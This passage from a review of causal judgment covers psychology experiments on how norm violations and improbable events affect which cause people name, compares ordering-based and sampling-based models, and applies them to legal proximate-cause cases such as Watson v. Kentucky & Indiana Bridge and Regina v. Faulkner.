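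Rule-breaking has the same effect. In one vignette, Suzy and Billy arrive at their office at the same time and set off a motion detector that responds when two people are in the room. Participants thought Suzy was less of a cause if Billy had been told to stay away than if he was supposed to be there.

The explanation offered by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues in *Causal Supersession*, an earlier report of this research, depends on how easily a cause could have failed to be enough. They take the idea from the philosopher James Woodward. Billy tells Suzy that he will throw a rock at a bottle if she scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The rock's hitting the bottle would have broken it in almost any circumstances, but scratching a nose breaks bottles only in very odd ones, so people hesitate to say that Suzy caused the damage. Similarly, if Billy comes to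 the office against orders, it is natural to think of the morning as it would have gone if he had obeyed. Suzy's arrival would not have set off the detector then. (If one person is enough to set it off, her arrival suffices with or without him, and the effect disappears.)

The same report contains evidence against a simpler explanation, that people have a fixed amount of causation to share out, so that more for Billy means less for Suzy. In its first experiment, 120 people read about a woman who finds the left half of a pair of bookends in an antique shop. Her husband, Bill, then gets the right half, either by buying it from a friend or by stealing it. Participants rated how much each of them caused the couple to own the pair.

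| | Bill buys his half | Bill steals it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | 5.00 | 5.68 |
| His wife | 4.78 | 3.02 |

Bill gains 0.68 by stealing and his wife loses 1.76, so the total falls. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan had earlier found that when an outcome needed every one of several causes, people could hold each cause fully responsible.

### From the explanation back to the norm

If speakers tend to name abnormal causes, a listener who knows this can infer that a named cause was abnormal. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of Suzy, who needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is strong in one subject and weak in the other, but not which is which. Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" The flatmate would naturally conclude that anatomy was her weak subject.

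Kirfel and colleagues explain the conclusion by supposing that the flatmate imagines both possibilities and asks what she would have said in each. She would have mentioned whichever subject was the weak one, anatomy or physiology, because passing it was the surprising part. Gerstenberg and Icard had already found in 2020 that people do explain simple physical events this way. Their participants watched two balls roll towards barriers, one of which let a ball through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. When a third ball could move through a gate only if both of the others got past their barriers, participants explained its movement by citing the ball that had been unlikely to get through.

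In the first of two experiments, Kirfel and colleagues told participants how the causes combined and gave them someone's explanation, and the participants inferred which cause was normal. In the second, participants knew how normal the cause was and inferred from the explanation whether the outcome had needed both causes or only one. Participants made both inferences with improbable events and with broken rules. The explanations were neutral written statements, so the inferences did not depend on a tone of delight like Suzy's.

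These results show that abnormality is part of what people learn from a causal claim. They don't independently test Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, though, because a listener can draw the inference just by knowing how people talk, without an ordering of worlds or any view about what causation is.

### Blame, conversation or responsibility?

Halpern and Hitchcock, Icard and colleagues, and Kominsky and colleagues hold that abnormality affects causal judgment by making some alternatives more relevant than others. Several psychologists and philosophers explain the pen result without giving normality that role.

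The psychologist Mark Alicke attributes this tendency to the wish to blame. In his view, people first react to Professor Smith as a rule-breaker and then overstate his causal part to justify the reaction. In Alicke's experiments from 1992, people were more likely to say that someone had caused a bad outcome if they thought badly of that person. The wish not to blame can have the opposite effect. When a faulty accelerator makes a car speed and someone dies, people may hesitate to call the blameless driver a cause. Lagnado and Channon found in 2008 that ratings of blame and causation rose and fell together, but we would also expect this if people blamed others partly for what they had caused.

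The bookends case was meant to test this explanation, because owning a matching pair is not a bad outcome that anyone could be blamed for. Denying that the wife caused it neither blames Bill nor excuses her. But a defender of Alicke could reply that owning a pair isn't quite neutral when one of the bookends is stolen. Alex's game is better evidence, because nobody is at fault for rolling a 12.

Machines are a further difficulty for explanations based on blame. Kominsky and Phillips (2019) found that people treated malfunctioning objects much as they treated people who acted immorally. In both cases, they named the one that violated a norm as the cause. Critics answer that verbs such as "touch" or "block" can make an object sound like an agent. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, therefore used videos of balls. They also stopped each video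 before the outcome, when a wish to blame someone for it should have little effect.

In their first experiment, 275 people watched two balls collide, which sent one of them towards a goal. A paddle could block its way or leave it open. Before each video, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was supposed to do something other than what it then did. They then completed the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal." In all three videos, people were more likely to choose an event if it violated the stated norm. Violating the norm multiplied the odds of choosing an event by about 14 in one video but by less than 3 in another, where people favoured the paddle's movement whichever norm applied. Henne and colleagues later concluded that this variation probably came from a preference for recent events. In their fourth experiment, the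 effect was no larger when the objects seemed more like agents.

A blame theorist can still say that people anticipate blame for what is about to happen. That reply is plausible when two cars are about to crash at a junction and one has just run a red light, but it is hard to believe when the objects are a ball and a paddle.

Driver is also associated with a conversational explanation. On this view, "the assistant caused the problem" is true, but saying it suggests that the assistant did something out of order, and participants reject that suggestion. Experiments by Kirfel and colleagues support part of this view, since listeners do take a causal claim to convey that the cause was abnormal. Supersession is harder to explain this way. Suzy does nothing out of order whether or not Billy has been told to stay away, so if "Suzy caused the motion detector to go off" were misleading only because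 of what it suggests about her, it would be equally misleading in both versions. The explanation has to add that speakers should mention the most informative cause, and that Billy's presence becomes more informative when he breaks a rule. Speakers can normally withdraw a suggestion without contradicting themselves, so one could test the view by asking people whether "the assistant caused the problem, but he did nothing unusual" makes sense.

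Samland and Waldmann (2016) suspect that people misunderstand the experimenter's question. "Who caused the problem?" can mean "Who is responsible for it?" In a version for children, Samland and colleagues replaced the staff with animals. Bears were allowed to take pens and hedgehogs were not, but a bear and a hedgehog each took five, leaving none. Five-year-olds and adults both tended to choose the hedgehog. Children may already use norms to select causes, or they may already take the question to be about responsibility.

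Sytsma and colleagues go further and argue that this is not a misunderstanding, because the ordinary concept of cause, at least as people apply it to one another, is close to the concept of responsibility. They had used this view to predict their results about habits. Group habits should not matter, because "everybody does it" is a poor excuse. A person who jaywalks every day should be more to blame for an accident than someone who does it once, because the habit made an accident more likely. The parking experiment partly supports their view. Ben's rare parking raised his causal rating only when he could have known about the truck, and what a person could have known matters for responsibility. But on their view Tom, the habitual parker, should have received the higher rating.

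Wires and balls are not responsible for anything, so this view does not explain why norms affect judgments about them. McDonald also notes that the effect persists in many stories whose questions avoid loaded words such as "problem". Sytsma and colleagues restrict their claim to people's actions, so these cases do not count against it, but the similar results for objects then need another explanation. If a single process explains both, it is more likely to involve the alternatives people consider than anyone's guilt. Drawing people's attention to an alternative changes their causal judgments in the same way a broken norm does, even when no norm is broken.

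Responsibility and normality could also work together. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested three theories of cause against ordinary people's answers about variations on one simple story. The theories were the 2005 definition, which uses only equations, and two that add normality to it, including Halpern and Hitchcock's. All three gave wrong predictions. They then used the responsibility view to repair the two theories that include normality, and these matched the answers. The 2005 definition could not be repaired this way.

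## Do people rank alternatives or sample them?

Halpern and Hitchcock use an ordering of worlds to find the most normal witness for each candidate cause. People may instead imagine several alternatives, normal ones more often, and judge a candidate by how many of them count in its favour. *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) presents a first version of this idea, and Icard and colleagues turned it into a measure of causal strength. Both approaches explain the story of the professor's pen, but they make different predictions about cases in which either of two events was enough for the outcome.

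### Checking alternatives at random

Suppose someone wonders whether the professor caused the shortage of pens by taking one. On the sampling model, she repeats these steps several times:

1. She imagines the professor either taking a pen or leaving it. The more normal an act is, the more often it comes up.
2. If she has imagined him leaving the pen, she checks necessity. She keeps the assistant's act as it actually was and asks whether the problem goes away.
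3. If she has imagined him taking the pen, she checks sufficiency. She imagines the assistant's behaviour afresh, with normal behaviour again coming up more often, and asks whether the problem still arises.

The strength of the cause is the share of checks that succeed. The two checks treat the assistant differently because, as Woodward argued, people require a cause to be necessary only in the actual circumstances, but want it to be sufficient in other circumstances too.

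Let F be the event she is judging and A the other event, with 1 for "happens" and 0 for "doesn't happen", and let P be the chance that she imagines something. If the outcome requires both events, the necessity check always succeeds, and the sufficiency check succeeds whenever A comes up:

strength of F = P(F=0) + P(F=1) × P(A=1)

If either event is enough, the necessity check always fails, because A actually happened and would have produced the outcome anyway. The sufficiency check always succeeds, so the strength is P(F=1). The table gives the results when a normal event comes up with probability 0.9 and an abnormal one with probability 0.1.

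| Event judged (F) | Other event (A) | Strength if the outcome requires both | Strength if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| abnormal | normal | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| normal | abnormal | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| abnormal | abnormal | 0.91 | 0.1 |

In the original pen story, the professor's act is abnormal and the assistant's is normal, so the model gives the professor 0.99 and the assistant 0.19. If both may take pens, each gets 0.91. The model therefore yields both abnormal inflation and supersession, and it explains why the assistant's rating rose when the professor was allowed to take pens. The numbers are not predicted ratings, since when both could take pens, participants leaned slightly towards saying that neither person was a cause.

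People who make only a few checks will get erratic answers. With five checks, about a third of people would find no support for a cause of strength 0.19, because 0.81<sup>5</sup> is 0.35. This could be one reason individuals' causal ratings vary so much.

### When either event is enough

Suppose the motion detector in Suzy and Billy's office goes off as soon as one person enters. Billy's boss has told him to stay away, but he and Suzy arrive together. To show that Billy was a cause, a theorist has to suppose that both were absent, so the witness is an empty office. The witness for Suzy is the same, which means an ordering grades Billy and Suzy alike, however abnormal it is for Billy to be there. The sampling model gives Billy a causal rating of 0.1 and Suzy 0.9. Icard and colleagues call the predicted drop in Billy's rating abnormal deflation.

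They tested the prediction in two experiments. Each recruited 480 people, of whom 426 passed the checks in the first and 370 in the second. One experiment used broken rules, such as ignoring a signal or stealing from a friend, and the other used improbable events. Each person read one story and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the event had caused the outcome.

| | Outcome requires both events | Either event is enough |
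|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy breaks no rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Improbable event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Probable event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The effect reversed in both experiments, as the sampling model predicts. The drop for broken rules is also hard to explain by blame, since people saw the wrongdoer as less of a cause than someone who did the same thing innocently. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may still play some part. Abnormal inflation was weakest in a story where the wrongdoer helped bring about something good, perhaps because people dislike giving wrongdoers credit.

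These experiments compared different stories, whereas an ordering ranks the causes within one story. Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, asked people to choose between two causes of the same event. One task used music boxes with stars on top, some of which spun more reliably than others. The big box needed two spinning stars to play, and the small box needed only one. Participants watched how often each star worked, saw two stars spin and the box play, and said which star explained the music. Other participants explained why a box had stayed silent.

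Across three experiments with 179 adults, 67 to 78 per cent chose the abnormal cause when the outcome required both events, although the lowest figure was not reliably above chance. When either event was enough, 79 to 86 per cent chose the normal cause. If people were comparing witnesses, they should have had no preference here, because the two causes share their only witness. Their preference for the normal cause is the clearest evidence against using an ordering of witnesses to explain which cause people name.

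In the two music box experiments, 61 of 64 children aged five to seven chose the normal cause regardless of how the box worked. They may have simply matched reliable stars to music and unreliable ones to silence. In a third experiment, visible fans pushed balls towards a goal, and 43 per cent of children chose the abnormal cause when the outcome required both events. Many children first answered "both" and chose one only when pressed.

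The same formula applies to the antidote that nobody needed. If the bodyguard's antidote has a 0.1 chance of being sampled, its strength as a cause of the victim's survival is also 0.1, which is close to the ordinary verdict. A theorist doesn't have to decide whether poison is more abnormal than an antidote. But the assassin's restraint, if it is normal, has a causal strength of 0.9 in this model, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock's rule excludes it as a cause.

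### Two broken norms

The sampling model also predicts how two violations combine when an outcome requires both events. In the first table, making F abnormal raises its strength by only 0.08 (from 0.91 to 0.99) if the other event is normal, but by 0.72 (from 0.19 to 0.91) if the other event is abnormal. The other event affects F's strength only through sufficiency checks, and people make few of those when F is abnormal.

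Gill, Kominsky and colleagues noticed this prediction only after Icard and his colleagues had published the model. They tested it in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (2022) with 1,000 people who read stories about moral norms and 3,000 who read about norms of proper functioning. In one story, Sam and Brook take a library's last two copies of a new book. Each either checks out his copy or, because he has unpaid fines, slips it into his bag, and participants rate whether Sam caused the library to run out. The other stories included a battery with two wires and an alien whose organs may malfunction.

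| Effect on the rating, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Moral norms | Proper functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Rise when F breaks a norm, if A breaks none | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| Rise when F breaks a norm, if A breaks one too | 2.75 | 1.55 |
| Fall when A breaks a norm, if F breaks none | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Fall when A breaks a norm, if F breaks one too | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The interaction went in the predicted direction in both experiments, with differences of 0.45 points for moral norms and 0.57 for proper functioning. Like the bookends experiment, this result counts against the idea that people share out a fixed amount of causation. Sam gains more when Brook has also broken a rule. If the total were fixed, Brook would then have to lose more, but people who had broken a rule themselves lost less.

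The model predicts the direction of the effects better than their size. Suppose that ratings rise in proportion to strength and that Sam's and Brook's acts have the same sampling chances, *p* when permitted and *q* when forbidden. The rise for Sam when Brook does nothing wrong is then (*p* − *q*)(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter of the scale, or 1.5 points. The observed rise for moral norms was 2.30, so something else must be raising the ratings of wrongdoers, and blame is an obvious candidate. For proper functioning, where blame is less relevant, the rise was 0.98, which is within the limit.

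Halpern and Hitchcock's model makes no prediction here, because an ordering compares worlds within one situation, not Sam's acts across two stories. Gill and colleagues therefore consider an extension that gives every witness a degree of normality on a single scale. Sam's witness is the world where he leaves the book and Brook takes one. That world is more normal if it would have been wrong for Sam to take the book. The extension predicts the interaction only if this gain in normality is larger when Brook has also broken a rule. Gill and colleagues leave open whether there is any independent reason to expect that.

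Neither ranks nor probabilities produce such a gain. If the two acts are independent, the rank of Sam's witness is the rank of his leaving the book plus the rank of Brook's taking one. A rule against Sam lowers the rank of his leaving the book by the same amount whether Brook is innocent or guilty, so ranks predict no interaction. Probabilities predict the opposite of what Gill and colleagues found. If normal acts have a probability of 0.9 and abnormal ones 0.1, a rule against Sam raises the probability of his witness from 0.09 to 0.81 when Brook is innocent, but only from 0.01 to 0.09 when Brook is guilty.

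### A hundred pairs of probabilities

Stories describe events as likely or unlikely without giving numbers. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) used boxes of coloured balls to vary the chances precisely in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*. Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if the left ball is green and the right ball is blue. He draws both and wins. The proportions of green balls in the left box and blue balls in the right box varied independently from 10 to 100 per cent, and 999 people each rated, for up to five games, how strongly they agreed that the green ball had caused Joe to win. In a second experiment with 1,013 people, either ball was enough to win.

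To get predictions from Halpern and Hitchcock's model, Morris and colleagues assumed that a draw is typical if its chance is above one half. The model then predicts that the green ball abruptly stops being a cause when more than half the balls in its box are green, but the ratings changed more gradually. When Joe needed both balls, the sampling model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.73, significantly better than the ordering model's. When either ball was enough, the correlation was 0.64, and the sampling model predicted the ratings much better than the competing models did.

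The ratings also departed from the sampling model in three ways:

- When either ball was enough, people rated the green ball as slightly less of a cause if the blue one was more common. The model predicts no effect, because the strength of the green ball is just its own sampling chance.
- When Joe needed both balls and was certain to draw a green one, the average rating fell to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the trend in the other games suggested about 0.43.
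- In those same games with a certain green ball, the ratings hardly depended on how common blue was. According to the model, the strength of a certain green ball equals the chance of a blue one, so they should have varied widely.

A rival model does better on these points. In 2020 the psychologist Tadeg Quillien proposed that people imagine many ways the game might have gone and judge how closely the event and the outcome are associated across them. In cases like Joe's, the green ball's strength as a cause is the statistical correlation between drawing it and winning. Quillien suggested that people look for causes that would make a difference in many other circumstances. For the same chances of 0.9 and 0.1, his measure gives these results.

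| Event judged | Other event | Correlation if the outcome requires both | Correlation if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| abnormal | normal | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| normal | abnormal | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| abnormal | abnormal | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The last column shows both abnormal deflation and the effect of blue balls that the sampling model missed, though the measure predicts a much larger effect of blue balls than was observed. The measure also explains what happens when a green ball is certain. Because the green ball's outcome never varies, it cannot correlate with winning or losing, so its strength is 0 however common the blue balls are.

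Quillien compared his measure with the others on the ratings Morris and colleagues collected. When Joe needed both balls, Quillien's measure correlated with the ratings at 0.87, against 0.73 for the sampling model. When either ball was enough, the sampling model did better, at 0.64 against 0.47. A version of Quillien's measure that adjusts each ball's score according to the other's reached 0.89 and 0.64, so it did at least as well as the sampling model in both cases.

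The interaction of two violations favours the sampling model. In the correlation table, abnormality raises an event's strength by 0.25 if the other event is normal and by 0.20 if it is abnormal. Gill and colleagues found the reverse. They tried 1,944 combinations of probabilities, and the sampling model predicted the observed interaction in all of them, while Quillien's model did so in 47 per cent. When the two events had the same probabilities, Quillien's model predicted no such interaction or a negligible one.

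But Gill and colleagues did not find the interaction in the ratings of Joe's game, although the sampling model predicts it for improbable events as much as for broken rules. People may treat a box of balls as an arithmetic problem, or the interaction may exist only for rules and proper functioning. A test with stories about improbable events would need a very large sample, because even the moral stories would need about 1,500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and improbability has a weaker influence.

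*Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 356 people saw a player draw a coloured ball from each of three boxes and win because he had at least two. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5, 50 and 95 per cent. People rated the ball from the 50 per cent box as the strongest cause, and their ratings of the other two did not differ reliably. Quillien's measure also ranks the 50 per cent ball first. The 95 per cent box nearly always gives a coloured ball and the 5 per cent box nearly never does, so winning usually depends on the 50 per cent box.

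The most normal way for the player to lose is to draw only the 95 per cent ball, and that world is the best witness for both the middle ball and the rarest one. A normality ordering therefore grades those two balls equally and puts the 95 per cent ball below them. People did not grade the two equally, and they did not put the 95 per cent ball below them.

Konuk and colleagues also asked about pairs of balls. People rated the pair from the 50 and 95 per cent boxes above the pair from the 5 and 50 per cent boxes, although they rated the 5 and 95 per cent balls similarly on their own. They evidently judged each pair as a unit instead of averaging its members. Both sampling models can account for this by treating "he drew both" as a single event. Under the 2005 definition of actual cause, such a pair is not a cause if one member is a cause by itself, because the other member is then superfluous.

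### Replacing the ordering with probabilities

If sampling chances behave like probabilities, a theorist might put probabilities directly into the definition of cause. Beckers and Vennekens (2015) did this in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, two years before Icard and colleagues published their measure. Beckers and Vennekens object that a normality ordering prevents typical events from ever being causes, because a witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. They also object that an ordering ignores how many witnesses there are, because only the best one counts.

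They illustrate both with a contest. A contestant throws a ten-sided die and wins a car if it lands on 1. Otherwise she gets a hundred more throws and wins only if none of them lands on 1. Her first throw is a 1, and she wins. That throw clearly caused her to win, since her chance of winning otherwise was about 1 in 40,000. But any world in which she loses contains a later throw of 1, which is atypical, so none is at least as normal as what happened. On an ordering account, the first throw is therefore not a cause. Even if the witness doesn't have to be at least as normal as what happened, the best one is a single losing sequence. Beckers and Vennekens give it a probability of 0.09, which would make the throw a very weak cause.

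Their own measure multiplies the probability that the outcome would have failed without the event by the probability that the event does not happen. For the first throw this is almost 1 × 0.9, or about 0.9. If any number below 7 had won the car on the first throw, the throw would have been typical, but the measure would still give it 0.4. The measure differs from the ordering for the same reason as in the example of the machine with a thousand parts, where many small possibilities together also count for no more than one of them in a ranking.

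Beckers and Vennekens also represent rules and frequencies separately. In their version of the pen story, the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7, but a norm gives the same act a second, much smaller probability. Their measure uses the second probability when there is one, so the professor's causal strength is close to 1. The assistant, who breaks no rule and takes pens with probability 0.8, gets 0.2. A theorist can therefore say both that professors usually take pens and that they shouldn't, whereas Icard and colleagues combine the two into one probability.

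The measure fails when either event alone is enough to produce the outcome. The strength of F is then the probability that A doesn't happen times the probability that F doesn't. F's strength therefore rises as F becomes rarer, but Icard and colleagues found that people rate F lower when it is rarer. The measure also leaves out supersession, because when an outcome requires both events, the strength of F depends only on the probability of F.

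### An event that only might have mattered

In each case so far, the event whose normality varied helped produce the outcome or would have been enough to produce it. A critic could say that a broken norm only draws attention to something that did contribute. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues varied the normality of something that contributed nothing. In their scenario, Mike knocks a bottle in a crowded bar, Jack reaches to catch it, Peter pushes Jack, and the bottle falls and spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill.

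The spill required both Mike and Peter, but people usually see Mike as more of a cause. Some theorists conclude that people think of causes as things that pass on force, which Mike did and Peter did not. The sampling model offers another explanation. Peter's push makes a difference only in alternatives where Jack would otherwise have caught the bottle, so people should see it as more of a cause if it is normal for Jack to catch the bottle.

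In the first experiment, 626 people read one version each and rated either Mike or Peter from 0 to 1. When Jack was slow and the bottle was hard to reach, Mike's rating was 0.80 and Peter's was 0.53. When Jack was a skilled juggler and the bottle was close, the ratings were closer, at 0.69 and 0.60. A second experiment with 2,086 people used five new stories. In one, paperwork makes James tired, and a barista secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee. Participants tended to rate the barista's part higher than the paperwork if James drank coffee every day. Across the five stories, the double preventer was rated 0.82 and the original cause 0.67 when the blocked remedy was normal, and 0.71 and 0.73 when it was not. The results varied a good deal between stories, and one story showed no reversal.

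Jack never touched the bottle, so his skill can matter only through what would have happened. Its effect is strong evidence that people consider alternatives, but it does not show that they sample them. The witness for Peter is a world where Jack catches the bottle, and a normality ordering also ranks that world as more normal if Jack is a juggler.

### Are sampling chances degrees of normality?

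Icard and Knobe distinguish the chance that a person samples an alternative from her belief about its probability. Someone may think the police almost never respect a certain right of defendants, and still readily imagine them respecting it when she hears of a case where they did not. Icard and Knobe cite studies in support, in which people asked for an alternative tended to mention things that were frequent and things that were good. Bear and Knobe found the same mixture in judgments of what is normal.

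Icard and colleagues did not test whether people sample alternatives. Their formula works equally well if P is any measure of normality between 0 and 1 that a person applies without imagining anything at random. The ratings therefore support the way the formula combines necessity with sufficiency more than they support the idea that people sample.

An ordering derived from sampling chances also makes any two worlds comparable, which a normality ordering need not do. The chances of imagining an event and of imagining its absence must add up to 1, and the chance of a whole world follows from the chances of its parts, so every world has a chance. Halpern and Hitchcock, by contrast, leave a healthy penguin and a sparrow with a broken wing incomparable.

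In recent versions of both sampling models, the chances depend on what actually happened as well as on normality. Konuk and colleagues describe a stability setting, the chance that an imagined alternative keeps an actual outcome without sampling it again. Quillien's model fitted their data best with a setting of 0.89. At that value, a drawn ball that had a 5 per cent chance would appear in about 90 per cent of the imagined games, and one that had a 95 per cent chance in about 99 per cent. The more normal ball still comes up more often, but both appear often mainly because the player drew them.

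O'Neill and colleagues inferred the chances from their participants' ratings instead of stipulating them. In the bar story, people knock against bottles all the time, and Peter pushes Jack on purpose. Yet the sampling model's best estimates were 0.40 for Mike's knock and 0.60 for Peter's push, which makes the push more normal than the knock. The estimates for Jack's attempt were 0.96 when it was normal and 0.93 when it was not. Four adjustable chances had to fit only four average ratings, so the data constrained them weakly. Fitting the chances this way opens the sampling model to Nappo's complaint about orderings, that a theorist can choose them to suit the verdict. Researchers could avoid this by asking a separate group how normal each event is and using those answers as the chances.

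## How does normality decide between causes in law?

Ratings of causal strength can fall anywhere on a scale, but a court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether or not the defendant caused the harm. American courts usually ask first whether the defendant's act passes the but-for test, which makes it a factual cause. The work of the doctor who delivered the defendant as a baby also passes this test, so courts then ask whether the act is a proximate cause, one with a close enough connection to the harm to justify liability.

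The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré argued in 1959 that lawyers settle the second question with the ordinary concept of cause. Causal judgments, they wrote in a sentence quoted in *Causation Outside the Law*, "appeal to a notion which is part of everyday life". People pick out something abnormal, or a deliberate human act, as the cause and treat everything else as background conditions. Knobe and Shapiro's *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021) traces Hart and Honoré's reading of the cases to two principles. A voluntary act that comes between the defendant's act and the harm breaks the causal chain, and so does a highly abnormal one. If a man drops a lit cigarette in some brambles and a stranger pours petrol on the smouldering patch, the stranger caused the fire that follows and the smoker did not.

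### The railway and the match

*Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 1910) arose when a tank car full of petrol derailed in Louisville one evening in June 1907. The petrol ran along the gutters for hours, and the vapour spread 500 or 600 feet. At about half past eleven, Charles Duerr struck a match in the street a block away. The explosion threw John Watson from his bed and fractured his jaw, and he sued the railway. Duerr said he had been lighting a cigar and knew nothing about the vapour, but another witness saw no cigar. The railway had dismissed Duerr that morning, and two men testified that they had heard him suggest setting "the damn thing on fire" twenty minutes before the explosion.

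The trial judge concluded that Duerr had acted from malice and ordered the jury to find for the railway. The appeal court reversed this because the jury should have decided what Duerr intended. If he was careless, any negligence by the railway was the proximate cause, since somebody was very likely to strike a match. If he meant to cause the explosion, his act was the proximate cause and the railway owed Watson nothing.

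Halpern and Hitchcock base an example on this case. Anne negligently spills petrol, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. Six yes/no variables record whether Anne is negligent, whether she spills the petrol, whether Bob is careless (he doesn't notice the petrol), whether he is malicious, whether he throws the cigarette, and whether there is a fire. Anne spills the petrol if she is negligent. If she spills it, Bob throws the cigarette if he is careless or malicious. The fire needs both the petrol and the cigarette, so Anne's act and Bob's both pass the but-for test.

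Carelessness, negligence and malice are all atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock usually leave different variables incomparable, but here they rank the three using a legal scale of guilty states of mind, which runs from negligence through recklessness to intent to harm. They treat a worse state of mind as less typical, so Bob's failure to notice the petrol is the most typical of the three, Anne's negligence comes next, and Bob's malice is the least typical.

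| | Bob is careless | Bob is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the actual world | Anne's negligence, Bob's carelessness | Anne's negligence, Bob's malice |
| Fault left in the witness for Anne | Bob's carelessness | Bob's malice |
| Fault left in the witness for Bob | Anne's negligence | Anne's negligence |
| More normal witness | Anne's | Bob's |
| Better cause | Anne's negligence | Bob's malice |

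The witness that shows a person to be a cause is a world without that person's fault but with the other person's. Removing the worse fault leaves the more normal world, so the person with the worse fault is the better cause. Anne therefore becomes less of a cause if Bob acts maliciously, even though she does nothing different.

The Kentucky court went further, holding that the railway was not a proximate cause at all if Duerr acted from malice. In the model, Anne remains a cause however wicked Bob is, because the actual world always contains two faults and her witness contains only one. Adding a rule that only the best cause counts in law would not solve the problem, because it would release Bob when he is careless. The Kentucky court quoted a rule that someone whose negligence combines with another person's is as liable as if he had acted alone. Grading causes therefore does not supply the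 cut-off that the law needs.

### A match, a ship and a suicide

The same difficulty arises when the consequences are remote. Halpern and Hitchcock tell a story that they attribute to *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877. A lit match aboard a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, Lloyd's suffers a large loss as its insurer, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. His widow sues, and the court rules that lighting the match did not cause his death.

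The reported case was a criminal appeal. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*, a guide to a later case that cites it, Robert Faulkner was a sailor on the *Zemindar* who went to the hold to steal rum. He bored a hole in a cask, lit a match to see how to plug it, and set the ship on fire. A jury convicted him of maliciously burning the ship. The judges whose opinions appear in Justia's *Regina v. Faulkner* quashed the conviction because the trial judge had told the jury to convict if the fire resulted from the theft, without asking whether Faulkner had acted maliciously. Neither source mentions an insurer, a suicide or a widow. That half of the story seems to be a later addition, and the decision doesn't show how courts treat long causal chains. Judge Fitzgerald came closest to that question when he refused to hold a thief criminally responsible for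 every result of a theft, including results the thief could not reasonably have foreseen.

The story can still illustrate the model. Halpern and Hitchcock treat five things as atypical, all present in the actual world: the lit match, rum near it, other flammable material, insurance with Lloyd's and the executive's mental instability. The suicide depends on an early link in the chain only if most of these five stay in place. They work out the first and last rows of this table, and the others follow in the same way.

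| Event judged as a cause of the suicide | Atypical conditions left in its best witness |
|---|---|
| Someone lights the match | rum, flammable material, insurance, instability |
| The rum ignites | flammable material, insurance, instability |
| The fire destroys the ship | insurance, instability |
| Lloyd's suffers the loss | instability |

The closer an event in the chain is to the suicide, the more normal its best witness, so the loss is a much better cause than the match. A cause is weaker when the chain needs more unusual circumstances to run to its end. Distance in time and the number of links make no difference in themselves. David Lewis gave an example of a chain that needs unusual circumstances. He writes a strong reference for one job candidate, so a second candidate takes another job and displaces a third, who moves elsewhere, meets a spouse and has a child who later dies. Lewis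 accepted that his letter was a cause of the death, but a highly sensitive one.

The ranking in the table depends on what counts as unusual. The *Zemindar* was carrying £50,000 worth of rum, sugar and cotton, so rum and flammable material were ordinary on board, and insurance is ordinary for a merchant ship. If only the match and the executive's instability are atypical, the same world is the best witness for both the match and the loss. The match is then as good a cause as the loss, though a court would still be unlikely to make the sailor compensate the widow.

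### Causation without normality

Some lawyers prefer to keep normality out of causation and decide separately who should pay. In the lecture *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, the Australian judge Edelman (2015) argues that causation should mean only necessity. The American legal scholar Richard Wright wants to replace terms such as "proximate cause" with ones that separate the question of contribution from the question of how far responsibility extends.

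Wright's test for contribution is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré first described it. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. In the dry forest, the lightning and the dropped match each belong to such a set without the other, so both are causes. The test treats the match and the oxygen alike, as Wright intends.

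Halpern objects that the test leaves "enough" undefined. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together were enough for her to die, and the drinking alone was not, so the test counts the poisoning as a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. But Halpern points out that the first two events guarantee her death whether or not she was alive then, so the third condition adds nothing to their sufficiency. One could also ask whether Pamela was immune or whether anyone had an antidote, and there is no obvious place to stop. In a causal model, the equations determine which events are enough for which outcomes. If the model includes a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, the shot is a cause and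 the poison is not.

The choice of variables still matters. In one of Wright's examples, 14 units of effluent are enough to cause an injury. One factory discharges 15 units and another discharges 13. If the first factory could only have discharged 15 units or none, the second factory's discharge is not a cause, because the injury never depends on it. If the first could have discharged any amount, the second factory's discharge is a cause, because if the first had discharged 4 units, the injury would have depended on the second's 13. Halpern thinks the answer should depend on what the first factory could control, and notes that the same choice arises in applying Wright's test.

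A theorist could also grade causes without normality, for example by Halpern's degree of responsibility, which gives each voter 1/6 in an 11–0 victory. The fire depends on each of Anne and Bob, so both have degree 1, whether Bob is careless or malicious.

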